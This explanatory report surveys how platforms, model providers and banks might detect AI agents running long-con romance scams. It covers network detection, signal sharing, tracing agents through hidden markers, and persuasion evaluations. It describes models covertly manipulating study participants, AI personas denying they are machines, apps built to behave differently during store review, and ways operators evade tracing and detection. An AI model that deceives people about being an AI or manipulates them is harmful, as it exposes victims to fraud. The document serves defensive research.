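An operator who wants to reach 10,000 people could use 100 accounts with 100 targets each, but each account would look unusually busy. Using 2,000 accounts with five targets each can make every account look ordinary, but the operator has to register and connect far more of them. A platform can then look for what the accounts have in common.

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to find coordinated accounts without examples of known fakes. A platform first lists the traces each account leaves, such as its devices, internet addresses, images, wording and times of activity. It then links any two accounts that share traces, and gives the link more weight if they share many or if the traces are rare. Sharing a phone is much stronger evidence than sharing a university's internet address.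 Finally, the platform removes links that could easily be coincidences and looks for clusters among the rest.

Suppose 10,000 people in a city use a dating app, and each writes to 20 others at random. Two users would share 20 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.04, recipients on average. A particular pair has only about a 1 in 130,000 chance of sharing at least three. But 10,000 users form almost 50 million pairs, so we would expect about 380 pairs to share three or more by chance. If the platform required at least five shared recipients to link two accounts, we would expect only about 0.01 pairs to qualify by chance.

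Two honest users may both write to the ten most popular people in town, because real people don't choose recipients at random. The platform can allow for this by shuffling the recipients among the senders many times, without changing how many messages each person sent and received. It then keeps only the links stronger than nearly all those in the shuffled data. Even these links might connect flatmates or two people who joined after the same party, so a person should review the cluster before the platform bans anyone.

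Shared wording used to be one of the easiest traces to find, because spammers copied their messages. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates Telegram discussions to test detectors, points out that language models make such surface signals easy to avoid. Earlier work by the same team combined several measures, including bursts of activity, repeated rhetoric and similarity in meaning. Similarity in meaning helps when hundreds of accounts push the same political claim, but it is much less useful for detecting romance scams, because thousands of honest couples also send each other similar messages, such as asking how the other slept.

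### Ranking accounts by trust

Another type of network analysis uses friendships instead of shared traces. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) introduced SybilRank. A "Sybil" is one of many false identities controlled by the same attacker. SybilRank assumes that fakes have few friendships with real users, even if they have many with each other.

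Staff first choose some accounts that they have checked and know to be real. SybilRank divides a fixed amount of trust among these accounts and lets it spread in rounds. In each round, every account splits all its trust equally among its friends, and its new total is what it receives from them:

new trust of an account = sum, over its friends, of (friend's trust / friend's number of friends).

In this example, three real users, A, B and C, are all friends with each other, and two fakes, X and Y, are friends with each other. C has also accepted a friend request from X. A and B are the checked accounts and start with 120 units each. In the first round, A and B each send 60 units to the other and 60 to C. In the second, C sends 40 units each to A, B and X, and X's 40 are the first to reach a fake. The table shows the result after three rounds.

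| Account | Friends | Trust | Trust per friend | Trust per friend if A also accepts X and B accepts Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (real) | 2 | 55 | 27.5 | 17.8 |
| B (real) | 2 | 55 | 27.5 | 14.8 |
| C (real) | 3 | 90 | 30 | 19.3 |
| X (fake) | 2 | 20 | 10 | 14.8 |
| Y (fake) | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

SybilRank divides by the number of friends so that popular accounts don't get an advantage. In this example, both fakes rank lowest because little trust has passed through the single friendship between C and X. If the rounds continued indefinitely, every account would end up with 24 units per friend, so SybilRank stops early. The number of rounds matters a lot in such a small network, and C and X would have tied after two.

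At Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension. Only about 5% of the accounts that staff investigated after user reports were fake, so checking SybilRank's list was a much better use of moderators' time.

This is less promising for detecting a long con. In the last column of the table, after two more real people accept a fake as a friend, Y has the highest score of all. SybilRank was designed for cheap, mass-produced fakes that can't befriend many real users, whereas an agent running a long con sets out to befriend them. *Íntegro* (2017) addresses this by predicting which real users are likely to accept fakes and letting less trust flow through them. According to Boshmaf (2016), it achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti. A gain that large can't apply to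 the accounts for which SybilRank was already 90% right, so it must have come where SybilRank did much worse.

Predicting who will accept a stranger may also help protect targets, since scammers look for the same people. But many dating apps have no friendship network for trust to spread through.

### Accounts that act at the same time

Attackers who run thousands of accounts often make them do the same thing at about the same time. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) used this pattern to find fake "likes" on Facebook. It looks for groups of users who liked the same pages at around the same times, and needs only a record of who liked which page and when.

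SynchroTrap extended the idea to other actions, such as uploading photos and following people on Instagram. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe how it works. It records each action's account, time and object, which could be the user being followed or the internet address the action came from. Two actions match if they have the same object and happen within a set period, such as an hour. The similarity between two accounts is

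matched actions / all distinct actions by either account,

where a matched pair counts once. If two accounts each log in ten times in a week and eight of the logins match, their similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. SynchroTrap then groups accounts by similarity. A can end up in the same group as C because both resemble B, even if they don't resemble each other. It marks groups above a certain size as malicious.

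In one month, it found more than two million malicious accounts on Facebook and Instagram, in 1,156 campaigns. Security staff checked a random sample and judged that more than 99% of the flags were correct. That precision is far higher than any in the dating-profile table, largely because thousands of strangers are very unlikely to do the same things together all week.

Cao and colleagues attribute this synchrony to the limited time for which attackers rent or hijack computers, and to customers' deadlines, such as a certain number of followers within a few days. A romance-baiting crew has no such customer, and its accounts pursue different people, so synchrony detection would have to rely mainly on shared addresses or devices. It would work better against the fake investors whom OpenAI found in WhatsApp groups, because several of those accounts had to post in the same chat.

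The SynchroTrap paper shows that an attacker can avoid detection by spreading actions out, but that this limits how fast the attacker can act, even with unlimited accounts. Such a limit ruins a business that sells 10,000 likes delivered within days, but it matters much less to an agent that sends a few dozen messages a day and waits weeks before mentioning money.

### Networks that use language models

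These older results come from a time when bots mostly copied and pasted text. *TeleTwin* reports that researchers have found real language-model botnets, which are groups of automated accounts that use a model to write their posts. It also cites BotSim, a simulated botnet on a Twitter-like platform, on which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy. But those detectors judged accounts one at a time, so the result doesn't show that evidence from links between accounts would also fail.

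Every covert influence network described in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI in some way, and Meta says it found them through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis. One commercial operation in Israel had over 1,000 Instagram accounts. Some of them used an AI service to write comments that suited each post and made the operation's main accounts look popular. The comments could all differ, but they had to appear under posts by the same main accounts, a pattern that synchrony detection can find.

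Meta concludes that behavioural detection remains effective against AI, but its evidence is limited because it can describe only the networks it caught. An Iranian network in the same report hid its internet addresses and used clean devices to avoid links between its accounts. Meta still caught it but doesn't explain how, and other networks may have used the same methods without being caught.

The clearest example of shared equipment is a gift-card scam that used more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and pages. The accounts filled groups with AI-generated images, then told people who responded that they had won a prize and had to pay a fee. They claimed to be in many countries, but a small number of devices controlled a very large number of them, and Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria. Posts also contained coded strings, probably so the operators could track their campaigns.

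None of these was a long con. Meta says that it has not yet seen criminals use agents on a large scale and that no one has automated a fraud from start to finish.

### What takedown figures leave out

Platforms publish impressive numbers of removed accounts, and most of the ones below come from Meta.

| What Meta removed | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres | First half of 2025 | 6.8 million |
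| Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres | 2025 | 10.9 million |
| Accounts, pages and groups in a joint operation with police | Around May 2026 | 1.4 million |
| Romance scammers posing as doctors | 2025 | About 23,000 |
| Accounts and other assets posing as Japanese women | Announced March 2026 | More than 15,000 |
| Fake Facebook accounts of all kinds | Last quarter of 2025 | About 1.1 billion |

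The WhatsApp figure appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WhatsApp takes down 6.8 million accounts linked to criminal scam centers* (2025). Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) gives nearly 12 million for WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram together in the same six months, which leaves about five million for Facebook and Instagram. The two counts are consistent, but it is much harder to say what they mean for victims.

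One problem with removal figures is that they count accounts rather than people, and operators who lose an account may open another. The joint operation in May contributed to 63 arrests, or about one for every 22,000 accounts, pages and groups removed. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, froze just over $3 million in the same operation, while Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025.

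It is also unclear what many of the accounts were for. Meta says in its March 2026 report that it disables most scam-centre accounts before they contact anyone, so it often can't tell which type of scam they would have run. *Meta bans nearly 7 million WhatsApp accounts* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes a similar statement about WhatsApp. Early removal is good for potential victims, but it means nobody knows how many of these accounts would have been used for a long con, or by an agent.

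Meta told the UK Parliament that it found 99.9% of the fake Facebook accounts it removed in the last quarter of 2025 before any user reported them. This figure excludes the fakes Meta missed, so it doesn't measure recall, the share of all fake accounts that Meta caught. It also partly reflects how rarely people report fakes, since someone who has fallen in love with a fake persona, for example, has no reason to report it.

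Researchers can measure recall by planting fake accounts and counting how many a platform catches. Cao and colleagues cite an early experiment in which Facebook's automated system detected only 20% of the fakes researchers had created, and users had flagged almost all of the ones it detected. The experiment took place before 2012, and Facebook's defences have changed since. Reddit's filters did better with the Zurich researchers' accounts, catching 21 of 34, although these were used to win arguments rather than to take people's money.

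A fall in reported activity is equally hard to interpret. Meta says scam-centre activity from Myanmar dropped sharply from October 2025 and was negligible by the end of the year. But in June 2026 the Associated Press reported on satellite images showing at least 25 new compounds there. The syndicates may have been rebuilding after a real decline, or some may have found better ways to hide their locations. Meta thinks that smaller operations continued.

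Platforms also have mixed incentives. According to a Reuters investigation cited by The Record, Meta expected to earn roughly $16 billion in 2024, about a tenth of its revenue, from advertising for scams and banned goods. Removal counts are evidence that a company is acting, but outsiders can't tell from them whether it is doing enough.

### What agents would still share

Hundreds of workers in a scam compound share one building and internet connection, and work the same shifts. During the May operation, SpaceX cut off thousands of the Starlink satellite kits that connected compounds to the internet. An operator who replaces the chat workers with agents doesn't need the building, so a platform can link the agents only if they have enough else in common.

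Devices are the best-supported possibility, because the gift-card network shows that operators who use AI may still run many accounts from the same hardware. But that network had a much stronger reason to economise on equipment than a romance scammer would. Suppose a separate phone and connection cost $150 per account. A spammer who makes $1 from each account can't afford that. If an account in a long con cultivates 20 people and 1% of them pay $5,000, it brings in an average of $1,000, so separate equipment takes only 15% of the revenue. These figures are invented, but they suggest that shared devices will expose cheap, high-volume fraud more reliably than long cons.

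The agents may also follow the same agenda. If an operator gave 500 accounts the daily agenda from the WhatsApp experiment, all their personas would fall ill on the fourth day. A platform that can read messages could find this pattern even if every message were worded differently. On an encrypted messenger, the platform would see only the timing and number of messages. An operator could also vary the agenda between accounts.

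Agents that depend on the same hosted model may all go quiet when it has an outage. A platform couldn't learn much from one outage, because many honest people are silent in any given hour. If an ordinary user is silent in 40% of evening hours, the chance of being silent during all of ten separate evening outages is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Among a million honest users, about 100 would still match by chance, so a match could only add to other evidence. The method would also fail if the operator had a backup model, as Gressel and colleagues did, or ran an open-weight model on separate machines. None of these studies tested the idea.

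The people still in the operation could be harder to hide. In the division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, about 40 people did everything except contact and trust-building. If agents pass hundreds of targets to a few senior operators, the platform may see many accounts suddenly appear on the same few devices. Operators could avoid this by sending targets to another app, but then many unrelated accounts would direct people to the same few contacts.

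Payments are probably the most durable link between accounts. Meta lists accepting payments, moving money and laundering it among the parts of fraud that AI has not automated. Hundreds of personas with different faces and writing styles may need to use the same mule accounts or cryptocurrency services. But the platform where a persona met its victim often has no record of the payment.

All of these links are easier to find in a large network. SynchroTrap flags only groups above a minimum size, because small groups of people often share addresses and habits for innocent reasons. One person running ten agents on ten phones would look much like ten strangers, and if the agents share only a payment route, the dating app has no way to connect them.

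## Who holds which signal, and what happens when they are combined

If ten fake profiles share only a mule account, the bank that holds the account can see ten strangers paying into it, but not the profiles they fell for. In a romance-baiting case, several companies usually hold part of the evidence:

- The dating app or social network sees the profile, the device and the first messages, until the pair move to another app.
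- An encrypted messenger sees when an account signed up and whom it contacts, but not what it writes.
- The model provider, if the agent runs on a hosted model, sees the agent's instructions and whatever parts of the chat the operator passes on. It can't see which app the messages come from or whether anyone pays.
- The bank or cryptocurrency exchange sees the payment and any explanation the customer gives for it.

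Only the victim sees the conversation from the first message to the last payment, and the scammer has spent weeks winning the victim's trust.

Evidence about the dating-app network that Anthropic exposed was scattered even more widely. The studio behind it used models from several companies, so no single provider saw all of its AI use. Apple and Google reviewed the apps for their stores, but the studio had built them to behave differently during review and could hide the outside payment processors until the review was over. It also varied code names between apps so that the stores' similarity checks wouldn't link them. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI labs and both stores.

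### Comparing the three kinds of signal

| | Conversation | Account behaviour | Links between accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest useful stage | Late contact or trust-building, when someone suggests another app or brings up investing | Registration or first contact | Registration for shared devices, extraction for shared payment routes |
| Privacy cost | High, because software reads intimate messages; lower if it runs on the user's phone | Moderate | Moderate to high, because it needs records of who contacts or pays whom |
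| Cost to evade | Low for wording, high for the request for money | Low for a patient operator | High for many accounts, low for a handful |
| Effect of automation | Removes copied scripts and weak English, but may add a model's style | Makes normal hours and a slow pace easy to keep | Removes the shared building, but leaves payments and any senior operators |
| Strength of evidence | Weak: most tests use short, reconstructed or machine-written scams | Moderate: tests on real accounts, mostly from before today's models | Strong for mass-produced fakes, weak for small long cons |

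Conversation signals are the only ones that show what the deceiver wants, but reading them intrudes most on users' privacy. A platform could use account behaviour to pick out a small group of accounts, then check only those for links or suspicious messages. That would expose far fewer honest users than reading everyone's messages, although it would miss any scammer whose account looks normal.

### How two weak signals add up

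To combine signals, a platform needs to know how much likelier each one is in a scam than in an innocent case. This is the likelihood ratio, which equals recall divided by the false-positive rate. The detector in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, has a ratio of 90. Each new signal multiplies the odds:

odds after the signal = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

If 1 conversation in 1,000 is a scam, the odds start at 1 to 999. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 90 raises them to 90 to 999, a precision of about 8%. A second, independent signal with a ratio of 20 raises them to 1,800 to 999, or about 64%. At that precision, a platform could send the account to a human reviewer or hold a payment while someone checks.

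The table shows what this means for a million conversations if the second signal appears in 80% of scams and 4% of innocent conversations.

| What the platform flags | Scams flagged, out of 1,000 | Innocent conversations flagged, out of 999,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Both signals, if independent | 720 | 400 | 64% |
| Both signals, if they share innocent causes | 720 | 1,998 | 26% |

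Requiring both signals means missing 280 scams instead of 100. The last row shows a more serious problem. If innocent people who show the first signal have a 20% chance of showing the second, rather than 4%, the second signal's ratio falls from 20 to 4.

Real signals often share causes in this way. Someone who has moved abroad for work may connect from a different country than the one in their profile, write at odd hours and send money home. All three look suspicious, but the move explains them all. To find out how much a second signal adds, a platform has to measure how often it appears among innocent accounts that the first signal has already flagged, not among users in general.

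Scams also tend to trigger several signals at once, because a careless crew that reuses photos may also reuse devices and bank accounts. Adding signals may then give a platform more evidence against scammers it would have caught anyway, without catching careful crews that reuse none of these.

Signals from different companies are more likely to be independent, because a dating app's photo check and a bank's record of a mule account measure different things. But sharing signals can make them less independent. If a dating app warns a bank about a customer and the bank then marks that customer as risky, a third company that receives both warnings may count the same evidence twice. A person could lose a dating profile, a messenger account and a bank account because of one mistaken flag. Companies therefore need to share the reason for each flag along with the flag.

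### What companies share with each other

Companies have tried to close these gaps with voluntary schemes. In 2024, dating, social media and cryptocurrency companies formed a coalition called Tech Against Scams. Fortune (2024) noted that it did not include Binance, a large exchange, or Tether, whose tokens scammers often use in romance-baiting. In March 2026, 11 companies signed an accord that commits them to share threat intelligence and coordinate their defences, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*. *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists Match Group, which owns dating apps, and OpenAI among the signatories. The accord therefore covers both a place where scammers meet targets and a company whose models they use. None of the 11 is a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange.

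The accord relies on the Global Signal Exchange, a non-profit clearing house that opened in January 2025. PPC Land says a bank, a telecoms company and a search engine may each notice part of the same scam but almost never tell each other, which is the problem the exchange is meant to solve. According to Google Cloud, the exchange has grown from 40 million web addresses to more than a billion signals, including phone numbers and email accounts, from over 100 organisations, some of them banks.

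A few shared identifiers can expose a large operation. Britain's National Crime Agency contributed 87 email addresses and four web addresses, which led Google to a West African criminal network and to the disruption of nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts (Lagonsin, 2026, *NCA data disrupts 50,000 fraud accounts in Google tool*). SecurityBrief Asia reports that Meta removed more than 30,000 fraudulent accounts and other items in five months using only signals from a Singapore government agency. A Meta manager said negotiating a separate data-sharing agreement with one partner normally takes two years.

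These results come from frauds that reuse a lot of equipment, and they measure what companies removed rather than money saved. The most useful identifiers also appear late in a long con. Scammers in the Chatterbox study typically gave payment details only after 70 or more messages. A shared list of payment addresses can protect the next victim, but the first victim has to recognise the scam and report it, which may take months.

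The Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* compared 12 private-sector schemes operating in the United States. Only four worked across industries, and none held all the data needed to follow a scam from beginning to end. Some companies joined, and often paid, but reportedly never contributed data or answered requests, and legal worries kept others from taking part. The schemes had no standard way to measure whether they reduced scams, so we know that sharing helps companies find accounts, but not how much it reduces victims' losses.

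### Tracing an agent to its operator's account

A victim can see what an agent writes, and a model provider can see which customer's account is generating text, but neither can easily connect the two. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose planting something recognisable in the conversation. It works in three steps:

1. An authorised investigator, such as a police officer or a platform's abuse team, sends the agent a message containing a hidden marker and records the time.
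2. The investigator asks model providers to search the text that their models received around that time.
3. A provider that finds the marker identifies the customer's account. It can then suspend the account or give the details to the investigator under the appropriate legal process.

The provider does the searching itself, so the investigator doesn't see other customers' conversations.

The simplest marker is an invented reference code. In the experiments, the search found every code planted in a conversation when the operator did not try to remove it. But an operator can destroy the code by having another program reword each incoming message before the agent's model sees it.

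The researchers therefore also tested markers made of writing patterns. They drew up a list of 30, secretly chose five for each conversation and had a model rewrite the human side to include them. The provider's detector declared a match if it found at least three of the five. An operator who knows the list still has to guess which of the 142,506 possible sets of five is in use.

The team tested this on machine-written conversations of 12 messages each.

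| What the operator does | Marked conversations traced |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| Rewords every incoming message | 83.1% |
| Knows the 30 patterns and rewrites any it finds | 19.2% |

The detector also matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations by mistake.

Using nine patterns instead of five made tracing much harder to evade. The search found 84.7% of the marked conversations even when the operator knew the patterns, although the false-match rate was probably higher too. The operator's rewriting more than doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers. This would handicap a romance scam, because an agent that never receives the name of the target's sister can't ask after her a week later.

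The operator could instead ignore any conversation with too many of the listed patterns, but honest people use these patterns too. In one test, an operator doing this would have had to drop 84% of unmarked conversations to avoid being traced.

Even with a false-match rate of 1.5%, a search would match about 150 innocent conversations if 10,000 were active on a provider's service at the time. But a long con gives the investigator time to repeat the search with new patterns. If the mistakes were independent, about two innocent conversations would match twice, and there would be only about a 3% chance that any matched three times. The real conversation would match all three times in about 90% of cases. The mistakes wouldn't be fully independent, because people who naturally use many of the patterns would match repeatedly. The researchers didn't test repeated searches.

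The method might also work on assisted scams. Workers in the compounds paste victims' messages into ChatGPT, so a code in one of those messages would end up in OpenAI's logs.

Tracing has several limits. The test conversations were short exchanges about everyday tasks, not weeks of courtship. The investigator needs a cooperative victim or a decoy to get access to the target's side of the chat. The provider must also keep records of what its models receive. If the operator buys access through a reseller, as the dating-app studio did, tracing may identify only the reseller's account. The method can't trace agents that run on the operator's own computers, since no provider receives the messages.

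### What model providers can check themselves

A provider doesn't need an outside request to compare all the conversations that one customer runs. The comparison can help even if each conversation looks harmless, because thousands of personas that follow the same sequence of romantic stages, and are instructed to deny being automated, are much more suspicious than one.

Legitimate companion apps also run thousands of affectionate characters, so the provider needs to know what the customer tells its users. An advertisement that promises real people would show deception, but the provider's logs don't include advertisements. A provider could ask large customers to identify their apps and then check how they advertise them. This would be less intrusive than reading more conversations, though resellers could hide the real customer.

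Banning an account may only delay a determined operator. In a biology case from the same Anthropic report, the operator of a banned service regained access within days by using new identities.

### Making an AI admit that it is one

Models tested in 2025 did not reliably disclose that they were AI when instructed to pose as a person. Gressel and colleagues reported the problem to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that August. In April 2026, Claude models still stayed in character in practically all the exchanges Anthropic sampled from the dating-app network. Those models were not Anthropic's most capable, so the sample doesn't show how its best models would behave.

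Disclosure laws mostly affect companies that intend to obey them. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Scammers will ignore this rule, but it could still help against a business like the dating-app studio, because a regulator could act on the false claim that the users were human without first proving that anyone lost money.

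A provider could go further and train its models never to deny being an AI when someone sincerely asks. Operators of hosted models couldn't turn this off with a simple instruction, but they could have a person answer the question, filter it out, or switch to an open-weight model. The rule would also need an exception for fiction and games in which the user knows the character is a machine.

### Checking that a real person is there

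A dating app can ask a new user for a live video of their face and compare it with their photos. This shows that a matching face appeared on camera at sign-up, but not who will write the messages. A scammer can hire someone to pass the check and then hand the account to an AI agent. Repeat checks at random times would be more expensive to evade, though the dating-app studio already had gig workers available for video calls.

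A personhood check instead aims to stop one person from opening many accounts, and it need not reveal the person's name. If each person could verify only one account, a banned scammer would have to find another person rather than another phone number. Unless people start renting out their verified accounts, such checks could hinder a small automated operation, such as one person running 200 agents from a flat, more than a big syndicate, which could verify an account for each of the hundreds of workers in a compound.

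Checks on dating apps would also miss many victims. SmarterArticles cites FTC figures showing that nearly 60% of people who reported losing money to a romance scam in 2025 said it had started on social media. Social networks have many more users with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and people hiding from a violent partner. An optional badge would let them do so, but a scammer could make an excuse for not having one or buy an account that does.

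Leaving the checking to users seems worse. In a 2023 British survey that SmarterArticles describes, 91% of 18-to-24-year-olds were confident they could spot a fake request for personal information, but only 27% said they would always check whether an unexpected contact could be trusted.

### Slowing the payment

By the time a bank sees a suspicious payment, the victim may have trusted the scammer for months. But UK Finance reported an average of 9.7 payments per romance scam case, so a bank has several chances to intervene.

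Suppose a scammer asks for ten equal payments and the bank holds each one for a day. If every hold has a 20% chance of persuading the victim to stop, the victim makes an average of 3.6 payments. But people who go ahead after one hold are likely to go ahead after the next. If half of the victims never listen and the other half have a 40% chance of stopping at each hold, the average rises to 5.7 payments, even though the first hold still stops 20% of victims. These percentages are invented, but they show why repeated holds may prevent fewer payments than one would expect from the success rate of the first.

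A hold is more useful if the bank uses the time to check the payment. It could ask the receiving bank whether strangers have been sending money to the same account, or phone the customer, although the scammer may have told the customer what to answer. Holds inconvenience people who are buying a house or helping a relative in an emergency, so banks have to choose which payments to delay.

Some victims will wait out any delay. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act of 2025 lets the police order banks to restrict the account of a person they believe is being scammed, even if that person disagrees. An order lasts up to 30 days at first, which works better against a long con than a one-day hold because it gives relatives and police time to talk to the victim. The order also takes away an adult's control over their own money on the basis of someone else's judgement.

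### Who must detect a scam, and who must pay

Refund rules affect detection because a company that has to pay for fraud has a stronger reason to look for it. Britain makes banks refund many people whom scammers have tricked into making a payment. Binar, a business website, gives the limit as £85,000 per case. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so the bank that holds a mule account also has a reason to find it.

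In the EU, the strongest existing protection covers payments that the customer didn't authorise. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish woman who entered her bank login on a fake website and lost about €700. In October, the court ruled that a bank must refund such a payment immediately, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can try to recover the money from the customer later. The ruling doesn't help most romance-baiting victims, because they authorise the payments themselves.

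New EU payment rules would go further, but they aren't in force yet. National governments approved them by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved them on 1 December, and a final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The new right to a refund is for people deceived by someone posing as their bank, so it wouldn't cover someone deceived by a fake girlfriend.

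Other parts of the package could help her victims. The receiving payment company would have to freeze suspicious transactions, according to TechRadar's *EU clamps down on online fraud and hidden fees*. Binar says a bank would also be liable if the fraud succeeded because it had failed to monitor transactions properly or block a suspicious payment. A romance-baiting victim might be able to use that rule, but would probably have to argue over what the bank should have noticed.

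Payment companies would also have to share fraud data with each other, which is currently voluntary. The law doesn't create the systems needed for this, and IT Finanzmagazin's *Die PSR verlangt Betrugsdatenaustausch, doch in Deutschland fehlt die Koordination* (2026) warns that Germany lacks the necessary coordination.

René Repasi, the lead negotiator, says in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* that online platforms will also, in certain cases, have to repay banks that have refunded victims. According to Binar, this applies when a platform knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Since victims rarely report someone they trust, a platform could host a long con for months without becoming liable.

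Australia places duties on more of the companies involved. Its Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, but most of these duties start on 31 March 2027 (ASIC, *Scams Prevention Framework*). When the government consulted on which platforms to include, it listed social media, search engines and instant messaging (Australian Treasury, *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams*, 2025). It didn't mention dating apps, where many romance scams begin.

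The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that companies could face penalties of up to A$50 million per violation, and that victims could sue for damages. Under the draft rules, victims with verified losses below A$3,000 would get their money back without a full investigation. The average Australian romance scam loss is well above that, so many romance scam victims would still have to show which company failed them. The evidence may be split across a social network, a messaging app and a bank.

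## How to test persuasion that takes weeks

Before a company releases a model, it would help to know how well an agent running on that model could carry out a long con. This requires a long-horizon evaluation, a test of persuasion or deception that runs over many sessions and days and measures what people do as well as what they say. Most existing tests last a single conversation, and some involve no people.

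### What one conversation can measure

Persuasion attempts are the simplest thing to count. The APE benchmark, which Kowal and colleagues introduced in 2025, checks whether a model tries to persuade someone on a harmful topic, whether or not it succeeds. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) summarises the results as showing that models differ widely and often attempt persuasion on topics where they would refuse direct help. Counting attempts can miss a long con, because an agent that asks about someone's day isn't visibly trying to persuade them of anything. It could go for weeks without making an attempt that the test would count.

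Other researchers measure whether people change their minds. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness or investing. In some conversations, the model secretly tried, for example, to make the person depend on it or spend more money. In others, it secretly tried to benefit the person or had no hidden aim. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging five to ten messages with the model. Their ratings moved by an average of just under 16 points in either direction.

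The researchers also ran existing manipulation-detection tools on the same conversations. Their scores barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved (0.14 for the best tool). Manipulative wording doesn't always change beliefs, and subtle steering can change them without triggering a detector. An evaluation of long cons therefore can't rely only on an AI judge's ratings of the agent's messages.

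Asking a model to predict the change works a little better. Four models read the conversations and predicted each person's final rating, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o, the most accurate, was off by about 14 points on average. Always guessing that nobody would change their mind would have given an average error of just under 16 points, and Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse than this baseline.

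Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only at the end of the conversation, so the changes may have faded by the next morning. They also didn't test whether people acted on their new beliefs.

Google DeepMind researchers measured people's actions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. About a third of the participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to push one option covertly and use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to the same model when it had the same covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. The rest read one-sided information cards.

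Participants then had a chance to act. In the policy studies, for example, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus worth about $3 to a campaign group. The group was invented, but participants believed they were giving up real money.

The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its policy messages when the researchers told it to and in 8.8% when they didn't, but the two versions often changed people's beliefs and behaviour by similar amounts. In an exploratory analysis, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Compared with the cards, the model did best in finance and worst in health. People in India responded differently from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Results from one country or subject may therefore not apply to another.

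These studies have the best outcome measure here, but participants needed to exchange only five messages with the model. The studies compared the model with cards rather than a human persuader, so they can't show whether an agent would outdo a scammer. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the contexts that still need testing.

### Going back a week later

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) followed up with its 120 participants after 24 hours and again after a week. Each person had completed twelve tasks with advice from an AI in a session of about 40 minutes. Some of the advice was neutral, and the rest came with one of four kinds of pressure: an appeal to authority, emotional urgency, a claim that most people agreed, or an appeal to the common good.

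The researchers combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction into one score from 0 to 1. Appeals to authority averaged 0.58, compared with 0.22 for neutral advice. On a separate index of how much of the effect remained after a week, appeals to authority scored 0.61 and neutral advice scored 0.32. People recovered about 28% more slowly after three or more manipulative interactions, which would be worrying in a scam with thousands of messages.

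These numbers are hard to interpret. Asif and colleagues don't report how many people followed the AI's advice, so a score of 0.58 could reflect a lot of compliance or a strong emotional reaction. The one-week index comes from a mathematical model adapted from the study of epidemics, not directly from what people did. Each participant also faced several kinds of pressure in the same session, so it is difficult to trace a later change in their trust to any one of them.

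The follow-up is still worth copying, but it tests only whether the effect of one session lasts for a week. It doesn't test whether trust grows over many sessions, which a long con depends on.

### Why a model's score depends on the test

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models to check whether the tests measure the same ability. If they all did, a developer could run just the cheapest one. In most of the tests, the model has to persuade another AI, for example to eat less meat or to accept a false claim. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to get money from a simulated person who has $100.

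The researchers compared how the tests ranked the models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.25 for the eight tests that gave consistent results when repeated. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Among the five models accessed through their providers, which included the most capable ones, the average correlation was 0.00.

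Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused nearly every round of MakeMePay. Leaving out refusals raised the average correlation to 0.34.

In a test where models had to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64% of its answers it corrected the claim instead of supporting it, a form of refusal that is easy to miss. When it did argue as instructed, it convinced the other AI in the test 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its overall score was low because it usually didn't argue for the claim.

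A model that refuses to play a con artist may still comply when asked only to build trust with someone. Developers should therefore split a long con into smaller tasks, as a scam operator would, and report refusals separately from success. They can also measure ability alone by testing a model before its final safety training. Those results better indicate what criminals could get from an open-weight model, because criminals can train the refusals away.

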